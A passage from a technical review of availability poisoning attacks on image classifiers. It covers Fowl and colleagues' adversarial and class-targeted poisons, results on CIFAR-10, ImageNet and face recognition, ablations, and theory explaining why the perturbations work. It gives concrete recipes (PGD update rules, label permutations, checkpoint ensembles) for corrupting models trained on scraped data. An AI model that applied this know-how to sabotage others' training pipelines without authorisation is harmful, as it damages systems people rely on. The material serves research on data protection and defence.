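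This independence also suits a social media company, which receives photographs gradually. Fowl points out that Huang's error-minimizing method needs the entire training set at once, because it keeps updating the network and the perturbations together. DeepConfuse, the noise-generating network that Feng and colleagues trained in 2019, takes five to seven GPU-days to prepare even for simple datasets. With adversarial poisoning, a company could train one surrogate and perturb each new photograph as it arrives. The CIFAR-10 experiments don't quite reproduce that situation, because the surrogate was trained on the same images it later perturbed.

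### Results on CIFAR-10

A ResNet-18 reached 94.56% accuracy when Fowl's group trained it on clean images and 6.25% when they trained it on the poisoned ones. Trained on the same poisoned set, MobileNetV2 reached 6.11%, GoogLeNet 7.03%, DenseNet-121 7.16% and VGG19 10.98%. Only VGG19 exceeded the 10% expected from random guessing. When trained on clean data, all five networks scored between 92.24% and 94.90%. The poison therefore transfers well to models whose architecture differs from the surrogate's.

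*Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, had already reported these figures and compared the attack with several alternatives on a ResNet-18. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%. TensorClog, which alters images to stall training by making the gradients vanish, left it at 84.24%. Huang's error-minimizing noise was the strongest alternative, leaving accuracy at 19.93%, and the adversarial poison reduced it to less than a third of that. Most of these alternatives were designed for poisoning, whereas PGD was designed to attack trained networks.

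The other rival, gradient alignment, came from the group's own paper on proprietary data. It chooses perturbations so that the training steps a victim takes on the poisoned images resemble the steps that would make it worse on clean ones. The workshop paper reports a result of 36.83% for this method, but the full preprint of June 2021 reports 53.67%. The preprint's figure is much closer to the 55.34% that the method had reached under independent training code, so the change probably reflects a different way of training the victim. The adversarial poison's result is 6.25% in both papers. In September 2021 the group moved the evaluation in its released code to a third-party training routine, which makes the comparison fairer because the poisoner's own training code may happen to suit the poison.

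The preprint also adds DeepConfuse to the comparison, and Fowl and colleagues found their attack substantially more effective than the existing methods. NeurIPS published the paper later in 2021 with a reworded abstract that leaves out the preprint's statement that adversarial examples with their original labels "cannot be used to train a classifier for natural images".

### How reliable the 6.25% is

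Fowl's group acknowledged in an appendix to the preprint that the untargeted attack is unstable and that their figures come from one of the better sets of poisons they made. The notes to the *adversarial poisons* code describe untargeted poisons as "more brittle" than class-targeted ones because their strength depends much more on the random starting perturbations. The group recommends random seeds that worked well for them and offers one of their best untargeted sets for download.

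The 6.25% is therefore close to the best the recipe can do, and a single run will probably give a weaker result. It is hard to tell from the main results how much weaker. The group reports a margin of ±0.17 percentage points for the ResNet-18, but this seems to measure the variation between victims trained on one fixed poisoned set. A new set of perturbations could change the result by much more. The five architectures are also not independent tests of the recipe, because they all trained on the same images.

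The figures also give the victim's accuracy at the end of training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, including Fowl, found that a leading error-maximizing poison was seven times less effective if training stopped at epoch 8. They recommend judging poisons by the victim's peak accuracy instead.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Fowl's group varied one part of the attack at a time. The table shows the clean test accuracy (%) of five victim models. All the attacks used a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

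| Attack on the surrogate | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training images) | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16.06 | 9.87 | 11.66 | 13.42 | 10.38 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 25.10 | 16.53 | 18.51 | 18.91 | 15.29 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 59.82 | 48.40 | 19.25 | 43.40 | 45.62 |
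| Single step | 65.32 | 76.35 | 47.50 | 59.44 | 74.77 |
| Feature-space loss | 82.41 | 83.26 | 78.53 | 81.83 | 82.30 |

More steps made the poison stronger against every victim, though the extra steps probably weren't needed to fool the surrogate. Nakkiran's PGD attack fooled its network 99.6% of the time within the same perturbation budget after only 10 steps. If Fowl's attack behaved similarly, the surrogate was already misclassifying nearly every image at step 50, yet the next 200 steps cut the victim's accuracy from 16.53% to 6.25%. Those steps most likely made the surrogate more confident in the wrong class, since the loss keeps rising as that confidence grows.

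Going from 50 to 100 steps lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 6.7 points, and going from 100 to 250 lowered it by only another 3.6.

The single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once at the original image and moves every value by the full 8/255 in the indicated direction. This is the largest perturbation the budget allows, apart from small losses where a pixel is already nearly black or white. Even so, the ResNet-18 kept 76.35% accuracy. PGD's perturbations are no larger, so their size cannot explain the damage they do. The random-noise result also counts against the idea that adversarial examples ruin training simply because they look unlike natural images, since noisy images don't look natural either and networks learn from them quite well.

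The Carlini-Wagner attack, introduced in 2017, works with the network's raw class scores. The version that Fowl and colleagues tested raises the second-highest score to change the classification. The ResNet-18 kept 48.40% accuracy, and results across victims ranged from 19.25% for GoogLeNet to 59.82% for VGG19. The attack is designed to get an image misclassified and may change it little beyond that point, which would fit the evidence from the step counts. This is a guess, because the experiment did not record how confident the surrogate was under each attack.

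The feature-space attack ignores the classes. It maximizes the magnitude of the feature vector, the list of numbers a network computes from an image before classifying it. The ResNet-18 trained on the resulting poison reached 83.26% accuracy. This suggests that greatly changing the surrogate's features is not enough, and that a strong poison also needs a loss that refers to the classes. The comparison is imperfect, because increasing the vector's magnitude may be a poor way to cause errors.

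Two other choices, the optimiser and the augmentation, made little difference. Replacing PGD's plain steps with SignAdam, which sets each step's direction from a running average of past gradients, gave 6.17% accuracy on the ResNet-18 and lowered VGG19 to 8.92%, so all five victims finished below chance. Removing the augmentation from the SignAdam version raised the ResNet-18's accuracy only to 6.96%, and no victim gained more than about 1.4 points. Fowl's thesis lists differentiable augmentation among the details that make loss maximisation work as a poison, but it was not essential at 250 steps. It may matter more in shorter attacks, which this comparison did not cover.

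Because the poisons are unstable, a difference of one or two points in these results could come from a lucky or unlucky starting perturbation. The differences between PGD and the other losses are far too large to explain this way.

### Changing the surrogate

Fowl and colleagues also crafted poisons with four other surrogates, including a small convolutional network (ConvNet). Each row below is one poisoned dataset, and the numbers are again the victims' accuracy in per cent.

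| Surrogate | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
| ConvNet | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| VGG19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |

No victim model kept more than 24% accuracy, so the attack does not depend on a special property of the ResNet-18. The small ConvNet surrogate produced about as strong a poison as the 50-layer ResNet.

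The table shows no tendency for a poison to work best on a victim that shares the surrogate's architecture. A VGG19 victim reached 20.88% accuracy when trained on the poison crafted on VGG19, nearly twice its accuracy after training on the ResNet-18 poison. MobileNetV2 also did better on its own poison (9.60%) than on the ResNet-18 poison (6.11%). A poisoner therefore gains little from knowing the victim's architecture, and the perturbations must contain something that quite different networks can learn.

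Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that adversarial attacks that are stronger and transfer better to other networks do not make stronger poisons. This does not necessarily conflict with the benefit of extra PGD steps, because the researchers favour peak accuracy as the measure, while the table above shows accuracy after full training.

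## What a network trained on adversarial poisons has learned

A victim that scores 6.25% on ordinary photographs has learned something systematic, but the score alone is not enough to tell what. Fowl and colleagues ran several tests to distinguish between two explanations. One is that a network processes adversarial examples so differently from natural images that a victim trained only on them classifies real photographs poorly. The other is that the perturbations add real features of other classes, and the victim learns to associate those features with the wrong labels.

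### A perfect fit to the poisoned images

The victim ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, and the other four architectures each classified at least 99.94% correctly. When the researchers tested the same networks on the original, unperturbed versions of those images, the ResNet-18 classified 6.16% correctly.

A network normally does better on the images it trained on than on new ones. For all five victims, however, accuracy on the clean versions of the training images was within a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on the test images. Fitting the poisoned version of a picture gave the victims almost no help with the original, even though the two differed by at most 8 levels in any pixel value.

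Fowl and colleagues point out that clean images act as adversarial examples for the victim. The original image is the poisoned one with the perturbation taken away,

$$x_i=(x_i+\delta_i)+(-\delta_i),$$

and $-\delta_i$ is as small as $\delta_i$. It is therefore a permitted perturbation that turns a correctly classified image into a misclassified one. Subtracting 6.16 from 99.99 shows that this happens for at least 93.8% of the training set.

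Because the victim fits the poisons, they cannot work by stalling training, which was roughly the aim of Huang's error-minimizing noise. The fit is consistent with both explanations, since under either one a victim can fit the poisons and fail on clean images.

### Giving each poison the label the surrogate sees

Relabelling the images without changing them should distinguish the two explanations. If the images were useless for learning about natural photographs, no choice of labels would help, but if they carry features of the wrong classes, labelling them with those classes should make them useful.

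Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct label of each untargeted poison with the surrogate's prediction for that image. A dog that the surrogate classified as a cat after the attack, for example, was now labelled "cat". They used either a one-hot label, which names a single class, or a soft label, which lists the surrogate's probabilities for all ten classes. They trained new victims on each version and tested them on clean CIFAR-10 images with true labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last row is a control described below.

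| Training images and labels | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons, correct labels | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Poisons, surrogate's class (one-hot) | 74.95 | 78.98 | 77.72 | 78.55 | 74.33 |
| Poisons, surrogate's probabilities (soft) | 75.88 | 75.69 | 73.57 | 70.26 | 69.46 |
| House numbers, surrogate's class (one-hot) | 31.13 | 30.19 | 40.71 | 40.31 | 34.18 |

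Relabelling raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98% with one-hot labels and to 75.69% with soft ones. Most of the relabelled pictures look mislabelled to a person, yet the network learned a great deal about natural photographs from them, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The workshop paper's abstract nevertheless says that learning on adversarial examples is "useless" for classifying clean ones, and reports the relabelling result in the next sentence. The abstract of the NeurIPS version drops that claim and keeps the relabelling result.

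The workshop paper also says that the relabelled poisons train networks almost as well as clean images do. This overstates the result, since accuracy is about 16 points below the 94.56% that the ResNet-18 reaches on clean data. Some of that gap probably comes from the visible content of the pictures, which contradicts the new labels.

### What the house numbers rule out

The surrogate provided the new labels, so the victim might have copied the surrogate through the labels and learned nothing from the perturbations. This was also an objection to the 2019 experiments.

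To test this, Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 surrogate to label images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Each image got one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a picture of a "7" might be labelled "truck". They then trained victims on these images and labels, and the ResNet-18 scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that any images labelled by the surrogate would have worked as well as the poisons.

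The control's 30.19% is three times chance, and GoogLeNet reached 40.71%, so the surrogate's labels do pass on something by themselves. House numbers lack both the poisons' perturbations and their animals and vehicles, so the control does not show which difference made the poisons better training data.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows why the second point matters. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, then used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on these unaltered photographs with the wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy, so the mistakes were informative. Ilyas's group replied that, for example, a half-trained network may label a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network that learns this association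 will recognise some real frogs.

Something similar could happen in the relabelling test. The attack was untargeted, so the wrong class depended on the photograph, and a dog that already looked a little like a cat was probably more likely to be relabelled "cat". Part of the 78.98% may therefore come from the visible content and the choice of label. Wallace's 49.7% can't be used to estimate that part, because his labeller was barely trained and its errors were natural.

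Wallace also had a digit classifier label Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. A new network trained on those pictures and labels reached 91.04% on handwritten digits. Labels on unrelated pictures can therefore transfer almost everything a network has learned about a simple task. The low score with house numbers may be partly due to that dataset.

Ilyas's group replied that consistent labels cannot be the full explanation. Nakkiran's non-transferring images were also labelled with the attacked network's predictions, but a network trained on them learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

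### How a perturbation can carry a class

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the relabelling effect for a network simple enough to analyse. It has one hidden layer and two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and it trains for an unlimited time on images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have little in common pixel by pixel. Earlier work had shown that such a network classifies an image $z$ by the sign of

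$$f(z)=\sum_n \lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights and $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ measures how similar $z$ is to the training image $x_n$. The network in effect compares the new image with every training image and lets each one vote for its own class.

An attacker who wants to move an image towards a new label $y'_n$ follows the gradient of $f$. The gradient is the weighted sum $\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k$, which adds up the training images of one class and subtracts those of the other. The perturbation looks like noise but is a faint blend of the whole training set. If a new network trains on the perturbed images with the labels $y'_n$, its answer on $z$ has the sign of

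$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n y'_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\epsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\lVert\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\rVert},$$

with new weights $\lambda'_n$ and an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$. The first term comes from the visible pictures and their false labels. The second comes from the perturbations, and its sign is always the original network's answer. Each perturbation points in the direction of its own new label, so the votes of the perturbations all add up. The votes of the visible pictures largely cancel when the new labels are random.

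Kumano and colleagues prove that with random labels the second term outweighs the first for most test images as the dataset grows, except for images that closely resemble a few particular training pictures. They also analyse perturbations added to pure random noise, with random target labels. The new network still classifies natural images correctly, although it never trained on one. This comes closer than the house numbers to isolating the perturbations, since neither the noise nor the choice of label contains anything useful. However, the theorem applies to a very small network. When every label is false in the same way, as in Ilyas and colleagues' second dataset, the contributions of the visible images do not cancel, and the proof requires an extra assumption.

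*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains this geometrically. In its account, natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. When a network learns to separate cats from everything else, training bends the decision boundary so that it passes just below the cat images and just above the others. An adversarial perturbation moves a cat image down through the boundary, about twice as far as needed to reach it. A new network trained on the perturbed images, with the labels the first network gave them, learns nearly the same boundary and so recognises clean cats. If the perturbed images keep their true labels instead, the boundary is the same but the labels on its two sides are swapped, so the network misclassifies clean images and the perturbed images act as a poison.

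On this account, the two explanations that Fowl's group contrasted are compatible. A perturbed image can lie off the surface on which natural images lie and still be displaced in a direction that depends on class. The paper treats its model as another way to describe the robust and non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. It does not explain why the same perturbations fool networks of different types, a property that a poisoner relies on when the victim's architecture is unknown.

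### Errors that run backwards

Fowl and colleagues next looked at which mistakes the victim makes. They used a class-targeted poison, which made the surrogate classify nearly every attacked image of a given class as one known wrong class. The surrogate's confusion matrix on the attacked images showed the same pattern as the victim's on clean test images.

The victim's errors reverse the surrogate's. If the poisoner pushes every dog towards "cat" and keeps the label "dog", the surrogate classifies the altered dogs as cats. The victim learns from the same pictures that cat patterns mean "dog", so it classifies clean cats as dogs. Its answer for a clean dog depends on which class the poisoner pushed towards "dog". If that was birds, the victim will tend to answer "bird". Nakkiran predicted this reversal in 2019 from the symmetry of the labels.

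In the released experiments, the poisoner perturbed each class toward the one three places later in the CIFAR-10 list, such as dogs toward "ship" and birds toward "dog". This makes the direction of the mapping visible, whereas both grids would have looked the same if the poisoner had swapped cats and dogs.

This test also avoids Wallace's objection. The victim trains on the true labels, and every image in a class gets the same target, so no label reflects how one image differs from others in its class. The victim could learn the surrogate's confusions only from the pixels.

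If a poisoned network has learned useful features but links them to the wrong classes, retraining only its last layer, which turns features into class scores, should correct the links. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* on a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison. They trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images and kept the rest of the network frozen. Test accuracy rose from below chance to 69.99%. The same procedure on a network with random, untrained features gave 35.97%.

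That result alone does not show that the features came from the perturbations, since a victim also learns from the visible pictures. A poison that added one random noise pattern per class, with no real features in it, gave 66.79% by the same method. With random noise, the useful features appeared in the first epochs and then deteriorated as the network came to rely on the noise. But they kept improving throughout training with the adversarial poison, while accuracy on clean images stayed very low.

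### Training without cats

In the last test, Fowl and colleagues took poisons relabelled with the surrogate's classes, deleted all the images of cats, and trained a new network on the rest. The network still recognised cats in clean test photographs.

The poisoner had used the three-place map to push airplanes towards "cat". After relabelling, the training set contained thousands of pictures of airplanes with cat patterns in their pixels and the label "cat". The network learned the label "cat" only from these images.

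However, the network classified clean frogs as trucks. The poisoner had perturbed cats towards "frog", so only the cat pictures had both frog patterns and the label "frog". Deleting them left the network with no examples of that label. The frog pictures were still in the training set, but they had truck patterns and the label "truck", so the network learned to associate the appearance of frogs only with "truck".

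The frog results show that the network learns from the visible picture as well as from the perturbation. In the full relabelled set, both are present for every class and they conflict, and the network usually follows the perturbations. Deleting the cats separated the two sources. The network then learned about cats only from the perturbations, and it classified them correctly. It learned about frogs only from the visible pictures, so it followed the false labels. These two sources correspond to the two terms in Kumano and colleagues' formula, although their proof covers only two classes.

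The result also has a consequence for data owners. Under Nakkiran's renaming, changing every label back to the correct one moves each of the network's answers back three places, so "truck" becomes "frog". A victim trained on the actual poison without its cat images should therefore classify clean frogs correctly. The perturbations that stop a model from learning frogs are in the cat images, so someone who publishes only perturbed frogs has not protected them.

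## Why one fixed wrong class usually works better

Fowl and colleagues used a class-targeted poison for the confusion patterns and for the experiment without cats, because it gives every image a known wrong class. Class-targeted poisons are also usually stronger. On CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, they do about as much damage as untargeted ones. On ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes, a model trained on untargeted poisons keeps more than half of its normal accuracy, while one trained on class-targeted poisons keeps almost none.

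### The objective with a label permutation

The class-targeted attack lowers the surrogate's loss on a wrong label $g(y_i)$, set by a permutation $g$ that leaves no class in place. For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues drew the permutation at random, which gave them the shift of three places, $i\to i+3$. For ImageNet they simply chose the same shift. One PGD update is now

$$\delta_i^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta_i^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(A_t(x_i+\delta_i^{t});\theta^*),g(y_i)\big)\Big),$$

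which differs from the untargeted update in the label and in the minus sign, because the attack now moves down the loss. The cost per image is the same.

### Results on ImageNet

For the surrogate, Fowl and colleagues downloaded a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They perturbed the whole training set, over a million images, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the result for 100 epochs. The table gives its accuracy on clean images.

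| Training images | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted poison | 45.07% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted poison | 3.57% | 1.45% |

Doubling the untargeted poison's budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while switching to a fixed target class at 4/255 lowered it by more than 41. The class-targeted poison was therefore far stronger than the untargeted one, even with half the budget.

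The researchers also compared the class-targeted poison with gradient alignment, their own earlier method, on victims trained for 40 epochs. Accuracy was 65.70% after training on clean data, 37.58% after gradient alignment and 1.57% after the class-targeted attack. Gradient alignment did about as well as the untargeted poison, though the victims of those two attacks trained for different lengths of time.

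ImageNet's class list puts related classes next to each other, so the shift of three often moves images towards a similar class. Chihuahuas, for example, move towards Pekinese. Many of the victim's mistakes may therefore be mix-ups between similar classes, which count as full errors in the 1.45% accuracy. Someone who only wanted to tell dogs from cars might lose less accuracy than that figure suggests.

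As on CIFAR-10, poisoning does little or no damage when the victim has enough clean images. In another set of 40-epoch runs, a network trained on a clean tenth of ImageNet reached 45.18% accuracy, and adding poisoned images for the other nine tenths raised this to 47.81%. With half of the images clean, adding the poisoned half lowered accuracy from 62.79% to 61.20%.

### An illustration with ten classes

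A small calculation illustrates why a fixed target might matter so much, though it leaves out most of what real networks do.

Suppose a training set has ten classes of equal size. The attack adds to each picture one pattern $\phi_t$, which is typical of the target class $t$. Every clean picture of class $t$ also contains $\phi_t$. A network that finds $\phi_t$ in a training picture can use it to predict the label $y$, and by Bayes' rule the probability of that label is

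$$P(y\mid\phi_t)=\frac{P(\phi_t\mid y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{10}P(\phi_t\mid k)}.$$

The class sizes cancel because they are equal. The result depends on how the poisoner assigns the targets.

Under a fixed permutation $g$, all images of class $y$ receive the pattern of class $g(y)$, and no other class receives it. The sum has only one nonzero term, which equals 1, so $P(y\mid\phi_{g(y)})=1$.

In a sink, the attack pushes several classes towards the same one, for example birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs towards "horse". Every image in those five classes then contains the horse pattern. The fractions of each class that contain it sum to 5, so an image with the pattern has each of the five labels with probability 1/5.

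If each image gets a random target, every class receives every pattern a tenth of the time. These rates sum to $10\times\tfrac{1}{10}=1$ across the ten classes, so each label has probability 1/10 given the pattern, which is what the network would predict without seeing the image.

The training loss shows how much a network gains by learning these associations. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label.

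| Rule for choosing the target | $P(\text{label}\mid\text{pattern})$ | Loss of a network that uses only the pattern | Improvement over blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed permutation | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Five classes into one sink | 1/5 | $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ | 0.69 |
| Random target among ten | 1/10 | $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ | 0 |

Under the permutation, the patterns alone are enough to fit the training set. With the shift of three, the network learns to predict "airplane" from the cat pattern, "bird" from the dog pattern, "cat" from the frog pattern, and so on for all ten classes. In the sink, the horse pattern only narrows the label down to five candidates, and the network must use the visible content to choose among them. Under random targets, the patterns don't help the network predict the label. If the random target is never the true class, the cat pattern only rules out the label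 "cat", leaving each of the other nine labels with a probability of 1/9.

A clean image of class $c$ contains $\phi_c$, so the network predicts the label $y$ for which it learned $P(y\mid\phi_c)=1$. This is the label with $g(y)=c$, as Nakkiran's argument about renaming the labels also implies. Because $g$ moves every class, the prediction is always wrong, and accuracy in this idealised case is 0%. The sink does much less harm. Clean horses are likely to get one of the five wrong labels, but a network that learned to recognise birds by their visible content would still classify clean birds correctly.

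Only a permutation gives this result for every class, because the patterns identify the labels with certainty only if no two classes share a target. With ten classes, each needs its own set of targets, and there are only ten targets to divide among them, so each set contains exactly one. Sending some dogs towards "cat" and others towards "ship" would do no harm in itself, but it would leave only eight targets for the other nine classes.

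The calculation leaves out the visible content, which also predicts the correct label with certainty, so it cannot explain why a real network follows the perturbations instead. Whether it does seems to depend on how strongly the attack has drawn the target's features into the image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made class-targeted poisons from a ResNet-50 with different numbers of PGD steps. A ResNet-18 victim ended training with 61.84% accuracy when the attack took 10 steps and 11.59% when it took 100. Both poisons had a fixed target for every class, so consistency alone is not enough.

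### The evidence for the concentration account

Fowl and colleagues hypothesize much the same explanation for their ImageNet results. They found that untargeted attacks can push images into a relatively small number of classes, which would resemble the sinks in the illustration. The added features would then carry little information about the label, so a network would ignore them. A class-targeted attack rules this out by construction.

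The hypothesis would also explain why untargeted poisons are so unstable, since the researchers suspect that the random starting perturbation strongly affects which class an image ends up in. They show the surrogate's predictions for one good untargeted poison, which spreads its targets well across the classes. The untargeted results in their tables come from one of their better poisons, so the typical advantage of a fixed target is probably larger than in those tables. They think a platform could reasonably pick a good untargeted poison, since it has the clean data needed to test several, but they recommend the class-targeted version because it is more stable and stronger.

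The starting point's large effect is harder to explain. Each image gets its own random start, so the differences should average out over the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. Some of the instability may come from the surrogate, because a full run trains a new one unless the poisoner supplies one, and the wrong class nearest to dogs may differ between surrogates.

The two attacks differ in their loss as well as in concentration. The untargeted loss rewards any move away from the correct label, while the class-targeted loss rewards confidence in one particular class, which might add stronger features however the targets are chosen. A test of the hypothesis should keep the loss the same and change only the rule for choosing targets.

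Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, ran a test of this kind. All their poisons lower the surrogate's loss on a wrong label, with 200 steps of PGD, and differ only in how they choose that label:

- a random class for each image;
- the class that the surrogate considers least likely for that image;
- the most confusing class, meaning the wrong class that the surrogate considers most likely;
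- the next class in the list, for all images of a class;
- a swap between neighbouring classes, so that the first and second trade places, the third and fourth, and so on.

The first three rules did not produce an effective poison. The last two, which assign every image in a class the same target and use a different target for each class, cut the victim's accuracy under attack from about 50% to between 30% and 35%. The most confusing class is probably close to what an untargeted attack would produce anyway, so the failure of that rule fits the explanation from Fowl's group well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the poisoner needs a consistent bias, with every image of a class pushed toward the same wrong class.

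The test applies to ordinarily trained victims only by analogy. Wang and colleagues wanted to defeat adversarial training, so they adversarially trained both the victims and the surrogate, and used a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Adversarially trained victims rely on robust features, whereas the poisons of Fowl's group work through non-robust ones. The reasoning about labels should hold for both kinds of victim, but an ordinary network might still learn something from a random-target poison that an adversarially trained one discards.

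### The exception on CIFAR-10

With ten classes, the advantage of a fixed target depends on the budget. Fowl and colleagues tested both attacks on five victims, always with a ResNet-18 surrogate and 250 steps. The numbers are clean accuracy in per cent.

| Poison | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97 | 40.14 | 41.06 | 42.91 | 33.99 |
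| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.49 | 23.79 | 23.05 | 20.90 | 20.53 |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 6.22 | 7.15 |

At 8/255 the untargeted and class-targeted poisons are about equally strong. The untargeted poison is one point stronger against ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, while the class-targeted poison is one point stronger against DenseNet-121 and four points stronger against VGG19. At 4/255 the class-targeted poison is 13 to 24 points stronger against every victim.

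The near tie is compatible with the concentration account. With ten classes, targets have less room to concentrate, and the untargeted figures come from a favourable set. At 8/255, both poisons also remove almost all the accuracy they can, so a real difference between them would be hard to see. At the smaller budget they remove less, and the fixed target has a clear advantage even with ten classes.

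### Better targets and better surrogates

After fixing the permutation, the poisoner still has to choose which features of the target class to add to the image and which network to take them from. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, changed both choices. They argue that a poison has to work on a network throughout its training, so the poisoner should attack surrogates from the whole course of training, not just a finished one. They train one ResNet-18 for 120 epochs, save a copy, called a checkpoint, every eight epochs, and use all 15 checkpoints together as the surrogate.

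The permutation is a shift of five places, $g(y)=(y+5)\bmod 10$. Instead of the loss on the label $g(y)$, the attack uses the features that each checkpoint computes just before its last layer. In simplified form it solves

$$\min_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big\lVert h_k(x_i+\delta_i)-\bar{h}_k(g(y_i))\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ in checkpoint $k$ and $\bar{h}_k(c)$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$. Each picture thus moves towards the centre of one wrong class in all 15 networks. The choice of the centre comes from earlier findings that, late in training, the features of a class gather tightly around their mean.

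Chen and colleagues compared the parts of the method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of only 2/255. All the methods except the ensemble of 30 separately trained networks used about the same amount of computation. The last column averages over five victim architectures.

| Method at 2/255 | ResNet-18 | Average of five victims |
|---|---|---|
| Poison of Fowl and colleagues, one surrogate | 41.35% | 45.1% |
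| 30 separately trained networks | 16.32% | 19.9% |
| 30 checkpoints of one network | 19.92% | 21.3% |
| 30 checkpoints, class-centre loss | 16.91% | 19.8% |
| 15 checkpoints, class-centre loss, steadier gradients | 14.68% | 17.5% |

Most of the gain came from using many checkpoints, and the class-centre loss and the smoothing of the gradients each added a few points. The checkpoints of one network did almost as well as 30 separate networks, with a thirtieth of the training compute. On the same image, their gradients pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, much like those of networks with different architectures, so each checkpoint added information that the others lacked. Increasing the number of checkpoints from 30 to 120 did not reliably help.

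The class-centre loss also helps explain why the feature-space attack of Fowl's group, which only made the feature vector longer, was so weak. The attack using the class-centre loss works on features too, but it moves them towards a particular wrong class and does far more damage with a quarter of the budget.

The victims' errors mostly followed the shift of five, but the victims also tended to predict one class regardless of the image. In the run that Chen and colleagues show, this was the first class, and the preferred class could change during training. Nothing in the illustration above predicts this bias, which shows that the victim learns more than ten simple associations.

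The kind of surrogate also matters. When Fowl and colleagues crafted their poison on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the victim models kept between 77.70% and 85.58% accuracy, which fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that robust networks pass on few non-robust features. Wang and colleagues made a stronger poison with a robust surrogate by training it from scratch alongside the poison, so that it learned to assign the perturbed images to their wrong classes. Their poison reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 13.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but poison from an ordinary surrogate reduced accuracy to 7.25% with a quarter of the perturbation budget.

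### Protecting some classes and not others

Fowl and colleagues also tried the class-targeted poison on face recognition, where each person is a class. They followed Huang and colleagues' set-up, which uses Webface, a collection of photographs of more than 10,000 people. They held back a fifth of the photographs for testing, picked 50 people at random to protect, and perturbed only those people's training photographs, at 8/255. They then trained the victim model on the perturbed photographs and the untouched photographs of the other 10,525 people.

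On clean test photographs of the protected people, the victim model's average accuracy was 8%, compared with 86% without protection and 16% with the error-minimizing noise of Huang's group. The experiment did not include an untargeted poison, so it doesn't measure the benefit of a fixed target. The surrogate was a network pretrained on Webface.

This result seems to conflict with the experiment without cats, which suggested that perturbing only one class would not protect it. The results probably differ because every remaining image in the cat experiment was perturbed, while most photographs in the face test were clean. Two experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest why this matters. In one, they left five CIFAR-10 classes clean and perturbed the other five towards the clean ones. The victim model did well on the clean classes but assigned every clean test image from the perturbed classes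 to one of the clean classes.

The illustration does not predict this. The pattern of a clean class appears both in that class's own images and in those of a perturbed class, so it does not determine the label. The network apparently used the perturbation as a marker and treated any image without it as a member of the clean classes, even when the image showed something else. Chen and colleagues conclude that, to the network, clean images from different classes are closer to each other than to the perturbed images that people cannot tell apart from them.

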